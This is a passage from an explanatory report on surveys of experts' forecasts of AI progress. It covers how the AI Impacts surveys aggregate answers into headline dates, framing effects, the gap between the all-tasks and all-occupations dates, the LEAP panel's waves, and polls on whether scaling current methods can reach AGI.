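If the standard deviation of each answer's error, $\sigma$, were 30 years (an illustrative figure) and the errors were independent, averaging the 1,714 answers on HLMI in 2023 would reduce the standard error to about nine months. With a correlation of just 0.2 between errors, the standard error of the average would be 13.4 years, barely lower than the 13.7 years from averaging 100 answers.

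AI researchers read the same papers and use the same systems, so their errors are surely somewhat correlated. The large shift after ChatGPT's release suggests that one event can move much of the field at once. The confidence interval around the 2023 result is narrow because many people answered, not because they agreed with each other. It shows how precisely AI Impacts measured researchers' opinion, but no survey can give a similar interval for how far that opinion is from the truth.

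Grace argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future of AI, and that the stated guesses of many informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is deciding. She doesn't claim that the dates are highly accurate. Her argument is a good reason to run the survey, but not a reason to prefer 2042 to 2035 or 2055.

Another set of answers gives some evidence that the dates are not arbitrary. The organisers also asked how far respondents' own areas had advanced towards human-level performance since they began working in them. If an area has made a fifth of the progress needed in five years, the whole advance would take 25 years at a constant rate. In 2023 the median projection from these answers was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI when the organisers asked directly. The projection may be too long, because 60% of respondents said that progress had been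 faster in the second half of their careers and only 17% said the first. It draws on researchers' knowledge of areas they have followed for years. But it comes from the same people, and an area such as speech recognition could reach human level long before machines can do other tasks, such as preparing an infusion.

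## How survey answers become a single date

AI Impacts calculates the year that ends up in the headlines rather than asking respondents for it. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts combine everyone's answers into one curve and read a date off it. Some choices in this calculation move parts of the result by centuries, though others hardly affect it. The wording of the question matters at least as much as the calculation.

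### From three answers to a curve

Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 10% chance of existing within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 and a 90% chance within 50. These were the median answers in 2023 among people who had to supply the years. To get a probability for every other year, the analysts need a curve $F(t)$ that starts at 0 and rises towards 1 as the number of years $t$ grows. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on the first round, used the gamma distribution, and the 2022 and 2023 analyses kept it:

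$$F(t) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(k)}\int_0^{t/\theta} x^{k-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

The scale $\theta$ stretches the curve along the time axis. The shape $k$ sets how the curve begins, because a higher $k$ gives a flatter start and a later rise. $\Gamma(k)$ is a constant that makes the curve level off at exactly 1. For each respondent, a computer looks for the $k$ and $\theta$ that bring the curve closest to the three stated probabilities $p_1, p_2, p_3$ at the years $t_1, t_2, t_3$, by making this sum as small as possible:

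$$\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left(p_j - F(t_j)\right)^2$$

For the respondent above, $k = 1.5$ and $\theta = 17$ work well. That curve reaches 10% after 5 years, 50% after 20 and 90% after 53.

The analysts then average the curves of all $n$ respondents, year by year:

$$\bar{F}(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

The headline date is the year in which the averaged curve, $\bar{F}(t)$, reaches 0.5. In the 2023 survey, that year was 2047, 24 years away. The curve gives the probability someone would get by picking one respondent at random and believing that person's forecast.

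### An illustration with three people

Take three imaginary respondents whose median waits are 5, 20 and 100 years, and give each of them the simple curve

$$F(t) = 1 - 2^{-t/m}$$

where $m$ is the person's median. This is a gamma curve with $k = 1$.

| | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with a median of 5 | 1 | 5 | 17 |
| Person with a median of 20 | 3 | 20 | 66 |
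| Person with a median of 100 | 15 | 100 | 332 |
| Averaged curve | 2 | 18 | 175 |

After 18 years, the three people put the chance at about 92%, 46% and 12%, which average 50%. The averaged curve therefore reaches 50% at 18 years, close to the middle person's median of 20 and far from 42, the mean of the three medians. Averaging probabilities limits one extreme person's influence because every answer must lie between 0% and 100%. If the most sceptical person changed her median from 100 years to 1,000, the mean of the medians would rise from 42 years to 342, but the averaged curve would reach 50% at 22 years instead of 18.

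That one change would affect the far end of the curve much more, lengthening the wait for a 90% chance from 175 years to more than 1,700. If she answered "never", the average could not rise above two thirds, so there would be no 90% date.

This is why recording "never" as 100 million years doesn't ruin the headline date. When AI Impacts asked in 2023 for the number of years until a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 and the mean was 784,000. If "never" answers account for nearly all of that mean, fewer than 1% of respondents gave them.

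The averaged curve is also wider than the middle person's own. She gives the event a 10% chance of happening within 3 years and a 90% chance within 66, while the averaged curve reaches those probabilities at 2 and 175 years. The extra width comes from disagreement between people, but a reader who sees only the averaged curve can't tell it apart from each person's own uncertainty.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

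Half of the respondents get the fixed-probabilities form of each question, in which they give a year for each stated probability. The other half get the fixed-years form, in which they give probabilities for set times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Answers to either form are points on a curve of probability over time, and someone with settled beliefs should produce the same curve either way.

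Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the averaged curve for HLMI reached 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities half but after 34 years in the fixed-years half. This is a framing effect, a change in answers caused by a question's wording rather than its substance. Used alone, the fixed-probabilities form would have produced a headline date of 2040, and the fixed-years form 2057. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The drop is still informative because both rounds used both forms. Even the fixed-years half's 34-year wait was shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022.

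The difference also appears in the raw answers, so curve fitting doesn't cause it. The median respondent asked for a year put the 50% point 20 years away, while the median respondent asked for probabilities gave 30% at 20 years and 50% at 40. Narrower questions show the same pattern. For the job of a retail salesperson, the median respondent asked for probabilities gave a 50% chance by 2043, while about 85% of those asked for a year put the 50% point in 2043 or earlier.

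Researchers had seen the effect in other forecasting studies before 2016, but Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which form of the question predicts better, so they averaged the two. The published 24 years is therefore a compromise, and the true figure may lie outside the range of 17 to 34. People who see the listed years of 10, 20 and 40 might take them as the range that the organisers consider sensible and hesitate to give the first a high probability, but the surveys did not test this.

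### What changes when the analysis changes

In December 2024, AI Impacts published *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), which reanalysed the 2023 answers using other curves, other ways of fitting them and other ways of averaging.

He had good reason to doubt the gamma curve. It has two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't pass through three points, and the earlier papers never explained why they chose it. The fitting rule makes matters worse by treating a miss of 0.05 as equally bad at every height of the curve, although 99% and 94% express far more different beliefs than 50% and 45%. In one case a respondent thought an event 90% likely within 150 years, and the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Adamczewski judges more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. He replaced the sum of squares with a measure that penalises such errors heavily,

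$$-\sum_{j=1}^{3}\left[p_j\ln F(t_j) + (1-p_j)\ln\left(1-F(t_j)\right)\right]$$

and also tried curves flexible enough to go through all three points exactly.

The combined result barely changed. Most of the original fits were acceptable, and Adamczewski says he does not fully understand why the bad ones had so little effect. A cruder check without gamma curves gives a similar result. In the fixed-years half, the mean probability of HLMI was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40. A straight line between those points crosses 50% after about 35 years, one year off the published figure.

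The method of averaging makes a bigger difference. Adamczewski takes the median probability for each year instead of the mean. In the illustration with three people, this would reproduce the middle person's curve, with 10% after 3 years and 90% after 66. In the real data, too, the median curve for every milestone he plots starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, with the probability concentrated in a shorter span of years. The 50% years for HLMI and FAOL stay close to the published ones because the two kinds of curve cross near 50%, but the dates for low and high probabilities can shift a great deal. With the mean, FAOL doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents whose curves stay near zero hold the average down for centuries.

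He chose the median for a convenient property (taking the median of the years gives the same curve as taking the median of the probabilities) and rates his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". Another option is the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls to 1.0%. This method fails on the survey data, however, because so many of the fitted curves are at practically 0% or 100%, and a single such value can decide the result. Choosing between these methods means deciding whether a researcher who says 0.1% knows something or is overconfident, which can't be determined from the answers alone.

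Adamczewski is much surer that a summary should show how far people disagree. Among respondents who were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years, 15% said 10% or less and another 15% said 95% or more. For FAOL, one large group of curves is close to zero in 2080 and 2100, and another is close to certainty. An average near 50% then describes hardly anyone's view, but it looks the same as it would if everyone were undecided.

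He also merged the HLMI and FAOL answers, with equal weight, into a single forecast for the automation of "all tasks or occupations". The merged curve reaches a probability of 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The middle half of respondents' probabilities for automation by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%. Most of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from the merger, since his new statistical methods barely change the 50% year for each separate question. Whether the merger makes sense depends on why the two questions get such different answers.

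### The gap between all tasks and all occupations

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates has narrowed by almost half since 2022, mainly because both dates have moved closer to the present. Measured from the time of the survey, the wait for FAOL has still been about four times the wait for HLMI in each of the last three rounds. In 2023, the waits were 93 years for FAOL and 24 years for HLMI.

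The analysts' curves add some uncertainty to the size of the gap between HLMI and FAOL. People who answered about FAOL in the fixed-years form gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, and their median answer for 50 years was 10%, so for most of them the 50% date is an extrapolation. A gamma curve through their median answers of 2% at 20 years and 10% at 50 would reach 50% after about 158 years, more than a century beyond the last year they were asked about. But the gap also appears without extrapolation. In the fixed-probabilities form, where people named the year themselves, the median wait for a 50% chance was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL.

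That comparison also rules out a small mistake in the questionnaire as the explanation for the gap. In 2016 the organisers accidentally asked about HLMI at 40 years instead of the 50 they used for other milestones, and they kept the error to keep the rounds comparable. The mistake affects only the fixed-years form, but the gap appears in both forms.

The definitions could describe different events, but the difference is small. For example, machines could do each of a hospital pharmacist's tasks while the job still needed a person to connect them. It is hard to see why automating that remaining work would take another 69 years when machines would already outperform people at research and engineering.

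Respondents may read "every task" loosely, as "nearly every task", which would affect their forecasts. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI systems would be able to automate given shares of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast gave a 50% chance of reaching 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50 years. If people think of something like 90% of tasks when they read about HLMI, and of the last job to be automated when they read about FAOL, their forecasts for the two would probably be a few decades apart. The 2018 figures would explain 25 years of that gap, or more if the final 1% of tasks is very hard to automate.

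Answers about a single job support this reading. In the 2016 survey, respondents whose first degree was from North America expected HLMI in 74 years, but didn't expect machines to be able to do an AI researcher's job for 124 years. Among those who had studied in Asia, the figures were 30 and 109 years. HLMI covers every task, including those of an AI researcher, so these dates can't both be right. The word "occupation" doesn't push every date back, since respondents in all three regions compared expected machines to be able to drive trucks in 10 to 13 years. People considering "every task" don't seem to think of the hardest work until a question names a particular hard job.

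The order of the questions probably strengthens the effect. Before the 2023 respondents reached the FAOL question, they dated the automation of four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and dated that too. Anyone who has just given 2100 for that occupation can hardly give an earlier year for all occupations. No such questions came before the HLMI ones. Organisers could measure the influence of order by asking some people to name the hardest task they can think of before they answer about HLMI, or by moving the FAOL question to the front. Everyone who answered about FAOL in 2023 went through the same sequence, so the data can't separate the effect of the order from that of the wording.

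Another difference, which the curves suggest can't be the main cause of the later FAOL dates, is that only the HLMI questions told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Someone who fears a war or an economic collapse might therefore give a later date for FAOL. If the two questions described the same event and FAOL respondents merely allowed for disasters that would prevent it for good, the share of HLMI arrivals prevented should grow with time, because there would be more years in which a disaster could have struck first. Instead, it shrinks. By about 2050, the averaged curves give 50% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL, so disasters would have to prevent 60% of the cases in which HLMI would otherwise have arrived. By 2110, the curves give 80% and 50%, which puts the prevented share at about 38%. Temporary setbacks would fit the curves better, but respondents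 would have to expect delays of many decades as the normal case.

The most likely explanation for much of the gap is that respondents read "every task" loosely and that the sequence of questions drew their attention to the hardest jobs. How much of the gap this explains is unknown. The word "occupation" may also have led some respondents to think of adoption instead of feasibility. According to Portfolio, the organisers still found the cause unclear after the 2024 round and mentioned definitions and wording as possible contributors.

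If the gap is mostly a framing effect, merging the two sets of answers may make sense. Adamczewski points out that AI Impacts already merges answers to the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions, which also differ widely. He adds that separate dates let people pick the one they like. He checked 20 publications that cite the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL; six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

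But merging the dates with equal weight assumes that both questions measure the same belief equally well. If the HLMI respondents forgot about the hardest tasks, their answers are too early for the definition they were given, and the FAOL date should get more weight. If the warm-up questions made people think too much about one profession that is hard to automate, the HLMI date should get more. The merged year of 2073 favors neither explanation and hides the disagreement readers would need to see to choose between them. Quoting both dates, each with its question's wording, is probably better, though it makes a clumsier headline.

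## Repeated forecasts by experts and superforecasters

When the average predicted date changes between AI Impacts surveys, part of the change may come from different people answering. Surveying the same panel repeatedly avoids most of this problem, and if enough of the questions have answers within a few years, it can also show which members forecast well. The Forecasting Research Institute started such a panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028.

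### Who answers, and how

LEAP began with 339 experts: 119 who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 who worked in industry and 68 economists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The organisers looked for prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a sample of AI researchers as a whole. Only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so LEAP, like the AI Impacts surveys, probably includes too few of the people who build the most capable systems.

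About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy. Most on the panel earned the title by finishing a year in the top 2% of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency, and the rest did very well on a public forecasting website. Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years. But that research used questions about world politics that organisers could score fairly soon, and the skill may not extend to forecasting AI in 2050.

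The organisers aim for one wave of questions a month and completed nine in roughly the first year. Each wave has a theme, such as science, robotics or security. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth wave, which tested the idea that AI systems will improve AI development so much that capabilities explode.

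Members also explain their forecasts in writing. In the first three waves, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, compared with about 16 minutes for the 2023 AI Impacts survey, and their explanations averaged 92 words. The organisers sometimes turn open answers into forecasting questions. They once asked members to list AI's cognitive limitations, then used the most common replies to write a question for the next wave. This keeps the main advantage of a canvassing while producing forecasts they can score.

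Short summaries can lose these explanations. In the fifth wave, superforecasters estimated when AI would beat the institute's forecasting benchmark. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment, the company that maintains the pool of superforecasters, complained that the institute's blog post on that wave left out nuances in the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but its complaint is a reason to read the explanations along with the medians.

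For many quantities, members give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median. Someone's 25th percentile is the value she thinks the outcome has only a 25% chance of falling below. These extra answers make it possible to separate each person's uncertainty from the disagreement between people. If forecaster $i$ has a distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$, and $\bar\mu$ is the average of the $n$ means, the variance of the pooled forecast is

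$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\mu_i-\bar\mu)^2$$

Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 20%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Individual uncertainty and disagreement then each contribute a variance of 25, half of the total. For the real panel, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individual experts' uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between them, across all the questions that allowed this analysis.

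### The first three waves

Many of the questions from 2025 are about quantities that outsiders will be able to check. The median expert expected that by 2030, generative AI would assist with 18% of working hours in the United States, AI would use 7% of the country's electricity, and autonomous vehicles would provide 20% of ride-hailing trips.

The background information for the question about working hours may well have lowered members' forecasts. The organisers told them that AI currently assisted with 2% of hours, but a later version of the underlying study put the figure at about 4.1%. The median expert's 25th percentile for 2030 was 9%, more than four times the figure members were given but only about twice the revised one.

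The second wave, in August and September 2025, included a harder target, the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected these seven mathematical problems in 2000, and only one had been solved when the panel answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts among the respondents. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the problems by 2040.

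Mathematicians had solved one problem in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution in the next 15 years would be $1-e^{-15/25}$, or about 45%, with or without AI. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but the comparison suggests that the median expert expected AI to speed up this kind of mathematics, though not enormously. Experts disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the chance above 81% and another quarter putting it below 30%. Some of the disagreement may come from the words "substantially assist", which could cover anything from finding the main idea to checking a long proof.

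Experts' forecasts differed little by profession. In 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 differences (7.8%) were statistically significant, compared with about 20 expected by chance. This seems to conflict with the gap Field and colleagues found between company researchers and academics, but with groups this small, moderate differences could go undetected, and most of the industry members didn't work at the leading companies. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts but expected slightly less progress overall.

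### The chances of AGI in Wave 8

From 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel answered questions about AGI, which the institute defines by what a 90th-percentile professional can do in non-physical work. The definition fixes human performance at its 2025 level, so the standard doesn't rise if professionals get better at their jobs.

The question had two parts. Panel members first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and a year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, but their median year was 2047.

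The dates are easy to misread because they leave out the 20% chance that the panel will not agree on AGI before 2100. Multiplying the two parts puts it back in:

| Year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Chance after multiplying by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

On these figures, the overall chance of AGI is still below 50% in 2050. A straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures reaches 50% in 2057 or 2058, which is a better estimate of when the panel thinks AGI becomes more likely than not.

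The products are only approximate because the person with the median answer to one part may not have the median answer to the other. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 30%, 80% and 95%. They put the chance of its arriving by 2050, if it arrives before 2100, at 20%, 50% and 90%, though not necessarily in the same order. The medians, 80% and 50%, multiply to 40%. If the answers do pair up in that order, the three products are 6%, 40% and 86%, and their median is also 40%.

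But suppose the expert who says 30% thinks AGI will come soon or not at all, and so gives a 90% chance that it arrives by 2050 if it arrives this century. Suppose also that the expert who says 80% gives a 20% chance, and the one who says 95% gives 50%. The products are then 27%, 16% and 48%, and their median is 27%. Pairing the same numbers differently can give a median of 48%. Multiplying each person's own answers before taking the median would avoid the problem.

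In the same wave, the median expert gave even odds that a model would have an 80% time horizon of at least eight hours on METR's software tasks by 2030. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public said 2037. The median expert's date for AGI is 20 years later than for this milestone, even though AGI requires no physical work. Either experts think that other professions are much harder to automate than well-specified software tasks, or they think that getting from 80% success to professional reliability will take a long time. Progress on the milestone has been quick so far. Before the wave closed, METR published a horizon of just over three hours, close to what experts expected for the end of the year.

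The organisers also asked members what would enable or block AGI by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the wave mentions the question but doesn't report the answers. The typical expert gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, so they must think something will probably hold it back until then. It isn't clear from the number alone whether that obstacle is a limit of current methods, a shortage of computing power, the cost condition in the definition, or doubt that the panel would agree.

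### How the same people changed their answers

Wave 8 repeated a question from the first wave about AI's impact on society by 2040. The question uses the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; and level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Members assigned probabilities to the levels, and each member's expected level is the average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

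Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This closed about half of the gap between the two groups. The level that superforecasters most often chose as most likely changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century." The public's mean rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

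Surveying new people each time would have produced roughly the same averages, but it wouldn't have shown how individuals changed their forecasts. Over the nine months, 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one, 11% lowered it by more than one, and 74% stayed within one level of their first answer. Much of this change cancelled out in the averages.

The revisions are also less dramatic than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, though the revisions concern social impact and the HLMI date concerns capability. Members could have brought their AGI dates forward by a decade without changing their view of AI's impact by 2040, or the reverse. People who drop out of a panel may also differ from those who stay, and writing explanations for months may change how the remaining members think.

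### A forecast of votes, reported as a probability

Some questions can't be settled by an outside measurement. In the first wave, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then forecast the percentage of panellists who would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030. The organisers plan to use what a panel says later as the outcome, a method called intersubjective resolution.

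The average expert's forecast for the rapid scenario was 23%. In their first version, published in November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the scenario. Critics pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone almost certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, and so should someone whose best guess is 30% but who is much less sure.

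Let $q$ be a member's probability that the rapid scenario really will be the best match. Let $a$ be the share of panellists she expects to choose it if it is, and $c$ the share she expects to choose it if it isn't. The average vote she should expect is

$$V = qa + (1-q)c \quad\text{so}\quad q = \frac{V-c}{a-c}$$

If everyone would recognise the right scenario, then $a=1$ and $c=0$, and a vote of 23% implies a probability of 23%. But if she expects 60% of panellists to choose "rapid" when it fits and 20% to choose it when it doesn't, the same vote implies a probability of about 8%. If 60% would choose it when it fits and nobody would when it doesn't, the implied probability is 38%.

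Even this assumes that members reported the average vote they expected. Suppose a member sees a 60% chance of a transformation nobody could deny and expects almost no progress otherwise. That member could answer 60%, the average vote, or 100%, the most likely vote.

One of the organisers defended the method, saying that it lets them reward accurate answers to a question that can't otherwise be scored, and that a crowd's judgements can be informative. Those are good reasons to ask the question, but they don't justify calling the answer a probability. By early December the institute had changed its wording to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

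The AGI question in Wave 8 also relies on the panel's opinion, but it avoids this mistake because members gave the probability of a definite event, that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI has arrived. However, the panel may recognise AGI years after it arrives, or declare it too early. The institute also plans to stop running LEAP in 2028, so there may be nobody to hold a vote in 2050.

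Critics also objected that even the slow scenario required substantial progress. In it, AI could write literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots could unload dishwashers in some homes. AI would have to do these things about as cheaply and reliably as people. Someone who expected no progress after 2025 had no lower option, and the label "slow" may have led respondents to think that this much progress was the least they should expect.

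The organisers replied that members only had to choose the closest match, so the slow scenario also covered less progress than it described. They added that some members thought AI had already reached it. The software part looks less demanding now. With the slope used in the report's earlier example ($b=1$), an 80% time horizon of three hours implies a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. But METR's tasks are tidier than most freelance work, and the slow scenario also involves robots. The average expert's 28% forecast for "slow" therefore combines votes from people who expect stagnation and people who expect substantial progress. Murphy and colleagues describe it as progress levelling off close to current capabilities, which fits only the first group.

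### Economic growth in each scenario

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used three scenarios with the same labels but asked directly for the probability of each. They then asked respondents to forecast the American economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one had come true. The sample was smaller than LEAP's, with 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry, 25 AI policy specialists, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, according to Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?*.

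On average, the economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, which leaves 38.6% for slow progress. LEAP's figure for slow progress was only 28%, but the groups were different, so the change of wording may not explain the gap. Despite the expected progress, the median respondent in every group forecast growth of only 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

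In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can shorten years of research to months or days. For this scenario, the economists forecast growth of 3.5% a year, and the experts as a whole about 4%. Growth of 3.5% would almost double the economy over 20 years, compared with a 64% increase at 2.5%. The economists also expected the share of adults in the labour force to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. Karger and colleagues attribute about half of the fall in the labour force, or around 10 million jobs, to AI.

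These would be large changes, but the American economy grew at a similar rate after the Second World War. In some economic models, growth is far faster if AI automates both production and research, because more output pays for more research, which raises output again. The economists' forecasts imply that something would weaken this cycle even once machines are better than people at most tasks. Respondents explained their general forecasts by mentioning slow adoption, an ageing population, government policy and possible infrastructure shortages. Slow adoption could restrain growth in the rapid scenario too, because the scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely people use it.

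Karger and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came from different views of how highly capable AI would affect it, rather than how fast AI would advance. Experts who agreed on a date for AGI would probably still disagree about growth and jobs afterwards.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a similar approach in LEAP's ninth wave, where members considered risks under particular scenarios. The method separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about its effects, but it makes forecasts harder to score. If 2030 matches the moderate scenario, nobody will be able to check the economists' forecasts for the rapid one.

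## What researchers believe about current methods

LEAP's forecasts don't show whether experts think AGI requires new methods or only more computing power and lower costs. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked about this more directly in a survey it published in March 2025. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

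### The AAAI survey and its wording

Francesca Rossi, then AAAI's president, picked 24 experienced researchers to write a report on 17 topics, and AAAI asked its wider community for opinions on the same topics. Of the 475 people who responded, 67% were mainly affiliated with academia and 19% with corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025). Respondents volunteered, so the results, like those of a canvassing, may not represent the whole community. With so few corporate researchers, the totals would barely reflect any disagreement between them and the academics.

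Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose robots and other "embodied" systems. TechSpot attributes the 76% to all 475 respondents, but if people chose the AGI questions in the same way, the figure describes a smaller group. If 55% chose them, for example, it would represent about 200 doubters out of 261 people. Those with strong views on AGI may also have been the most likely to answer.

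The AAAI survey's wording doesn't settle what counts as scaling or as a current approach. In the narrow sense, scaling concerns only training, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which considers how AI might advance beyond human level, also counts extra computation at answer time. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. Developers had long used it to tune chatbots, but using it to train models extensively on mathematics and programming problems was still new at the time of the survey. Respondents could have seen this either as a current approach on a larger scale or as a new idea that showed scaling wasn't enough.

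Tool use raises the same difficulty. *Position* (2026) contrasts a single, ever-larger model with "agentic" systems, and argues that agentic systems can overcome the diminishing returns from scaling. But the agents in these systems are usually language models themselves, so a reader who agrees with the paper could have given AAAI either answer. Suppose that in 2030 a system does all of a hospital pharmacist's desk work because its developers trained it on simulated wards, connected it to a drug database and let it keep notes. Some doubters would admit they had been wrong, and others would say that the notes and the database supplied what earlier methods lacked.

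Progress can also come from better methods without faster growth in computing power. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's confidential research and data on unreleased models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*. In November 2026, METR concluded that the company's models had improved 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, and that faster scaling of training computation was not the reason. Researchers' opinions about "scaling" may not cover such improvements.

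Press reports narrowed the question or overstated the answer. The Decoder's headline replaced "current AI approaches" with language models, while TechSpot described the question as one about adding computing power and data. Gizmodo reported that the field was pursuing AGI "the wrong way", which doesn't follow, because a method can be a necessary part of AGI without being enough. AAAI's survey also found that 84% of respondents think neural networks alone are insufficient, according to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI*. That is a different claim, because a neural network that can run a calculator is no longer working alone, even if its developers change nothing else.

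### A smaller poll from October 2026

Cybernews asked 103 researchers whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. According to Playtech, 52.4% said it does, 19.4% said current methods are enough and 26.2% said they might be. The drop from AAAI's 76% to 52.4% could come from the different answer options, so it doesn't show that researchers have become less sceptical. Someone who thinks scaling is unlikely to work could still have told Cybernews that current methods "might" be enough, an option that AAAI didn't offer in that form.

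The samples differ too. Cybernews accepted anyone who had published or contributed to work on AI, including papers that weren't peer-reviewed, and 43.7% of its respondents were in Europe, while most of AAAI's were in North America. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, so the Cybernews poll can't establish that most researchers think a breakthrough is needed.

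Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. The percentages correspond to 23 people who said AGI already exists but only 20 who said current methods are enough to reach it. At least three people therefore thought AGI existed but did not say that current methods were enough. They may have used "AGI" loosely or taken "breakthrough" to include one that had already happened.

Larger polls published in 2026 add little about researchers' views of current methods. The latest AI Impacts survey had about 15 times as many respondents, but the results Portfolio reports are about dates and risks, not methods. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* polled foreign-policy experts, so their agreement that the future of AI capabilities is highly uncertain is not much evidence about neural networks.

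### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies and nine were academics. The interviews were about automating AI research, a narrower goal than AGI, but they covered the same dispute about methods.

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path through incremental improvements. The academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles that only conceptual breakthroughs could remove. One doctoral student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work by searching through enormous numbers of possible designs. People on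 both sides thought having good research ideas would be harder to automate than carrying them out.

Experience may explain the company researchers' confidence. A former company researcher said that people inside remembered others' objections from two and four years earlier, which had "turned out to be false". Academics described a culture that rewards criticism and in which people remember decades of broken promises. But people who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join the companies, and companies need to impress investors.

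The four former employees provide a small test of these explanations. They have seen the work from inside but no longer have the same reasons to promote it. If experience alone produced the confidence, they should have kept it, but their views were mixed. Four people can't settle this, particularly as some may have left because they disagreed with their employers. Field and colleagues also did not recruit at random, and they used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants' positions when comparing groups. The division is therefore better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

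### World models, symbols and programs

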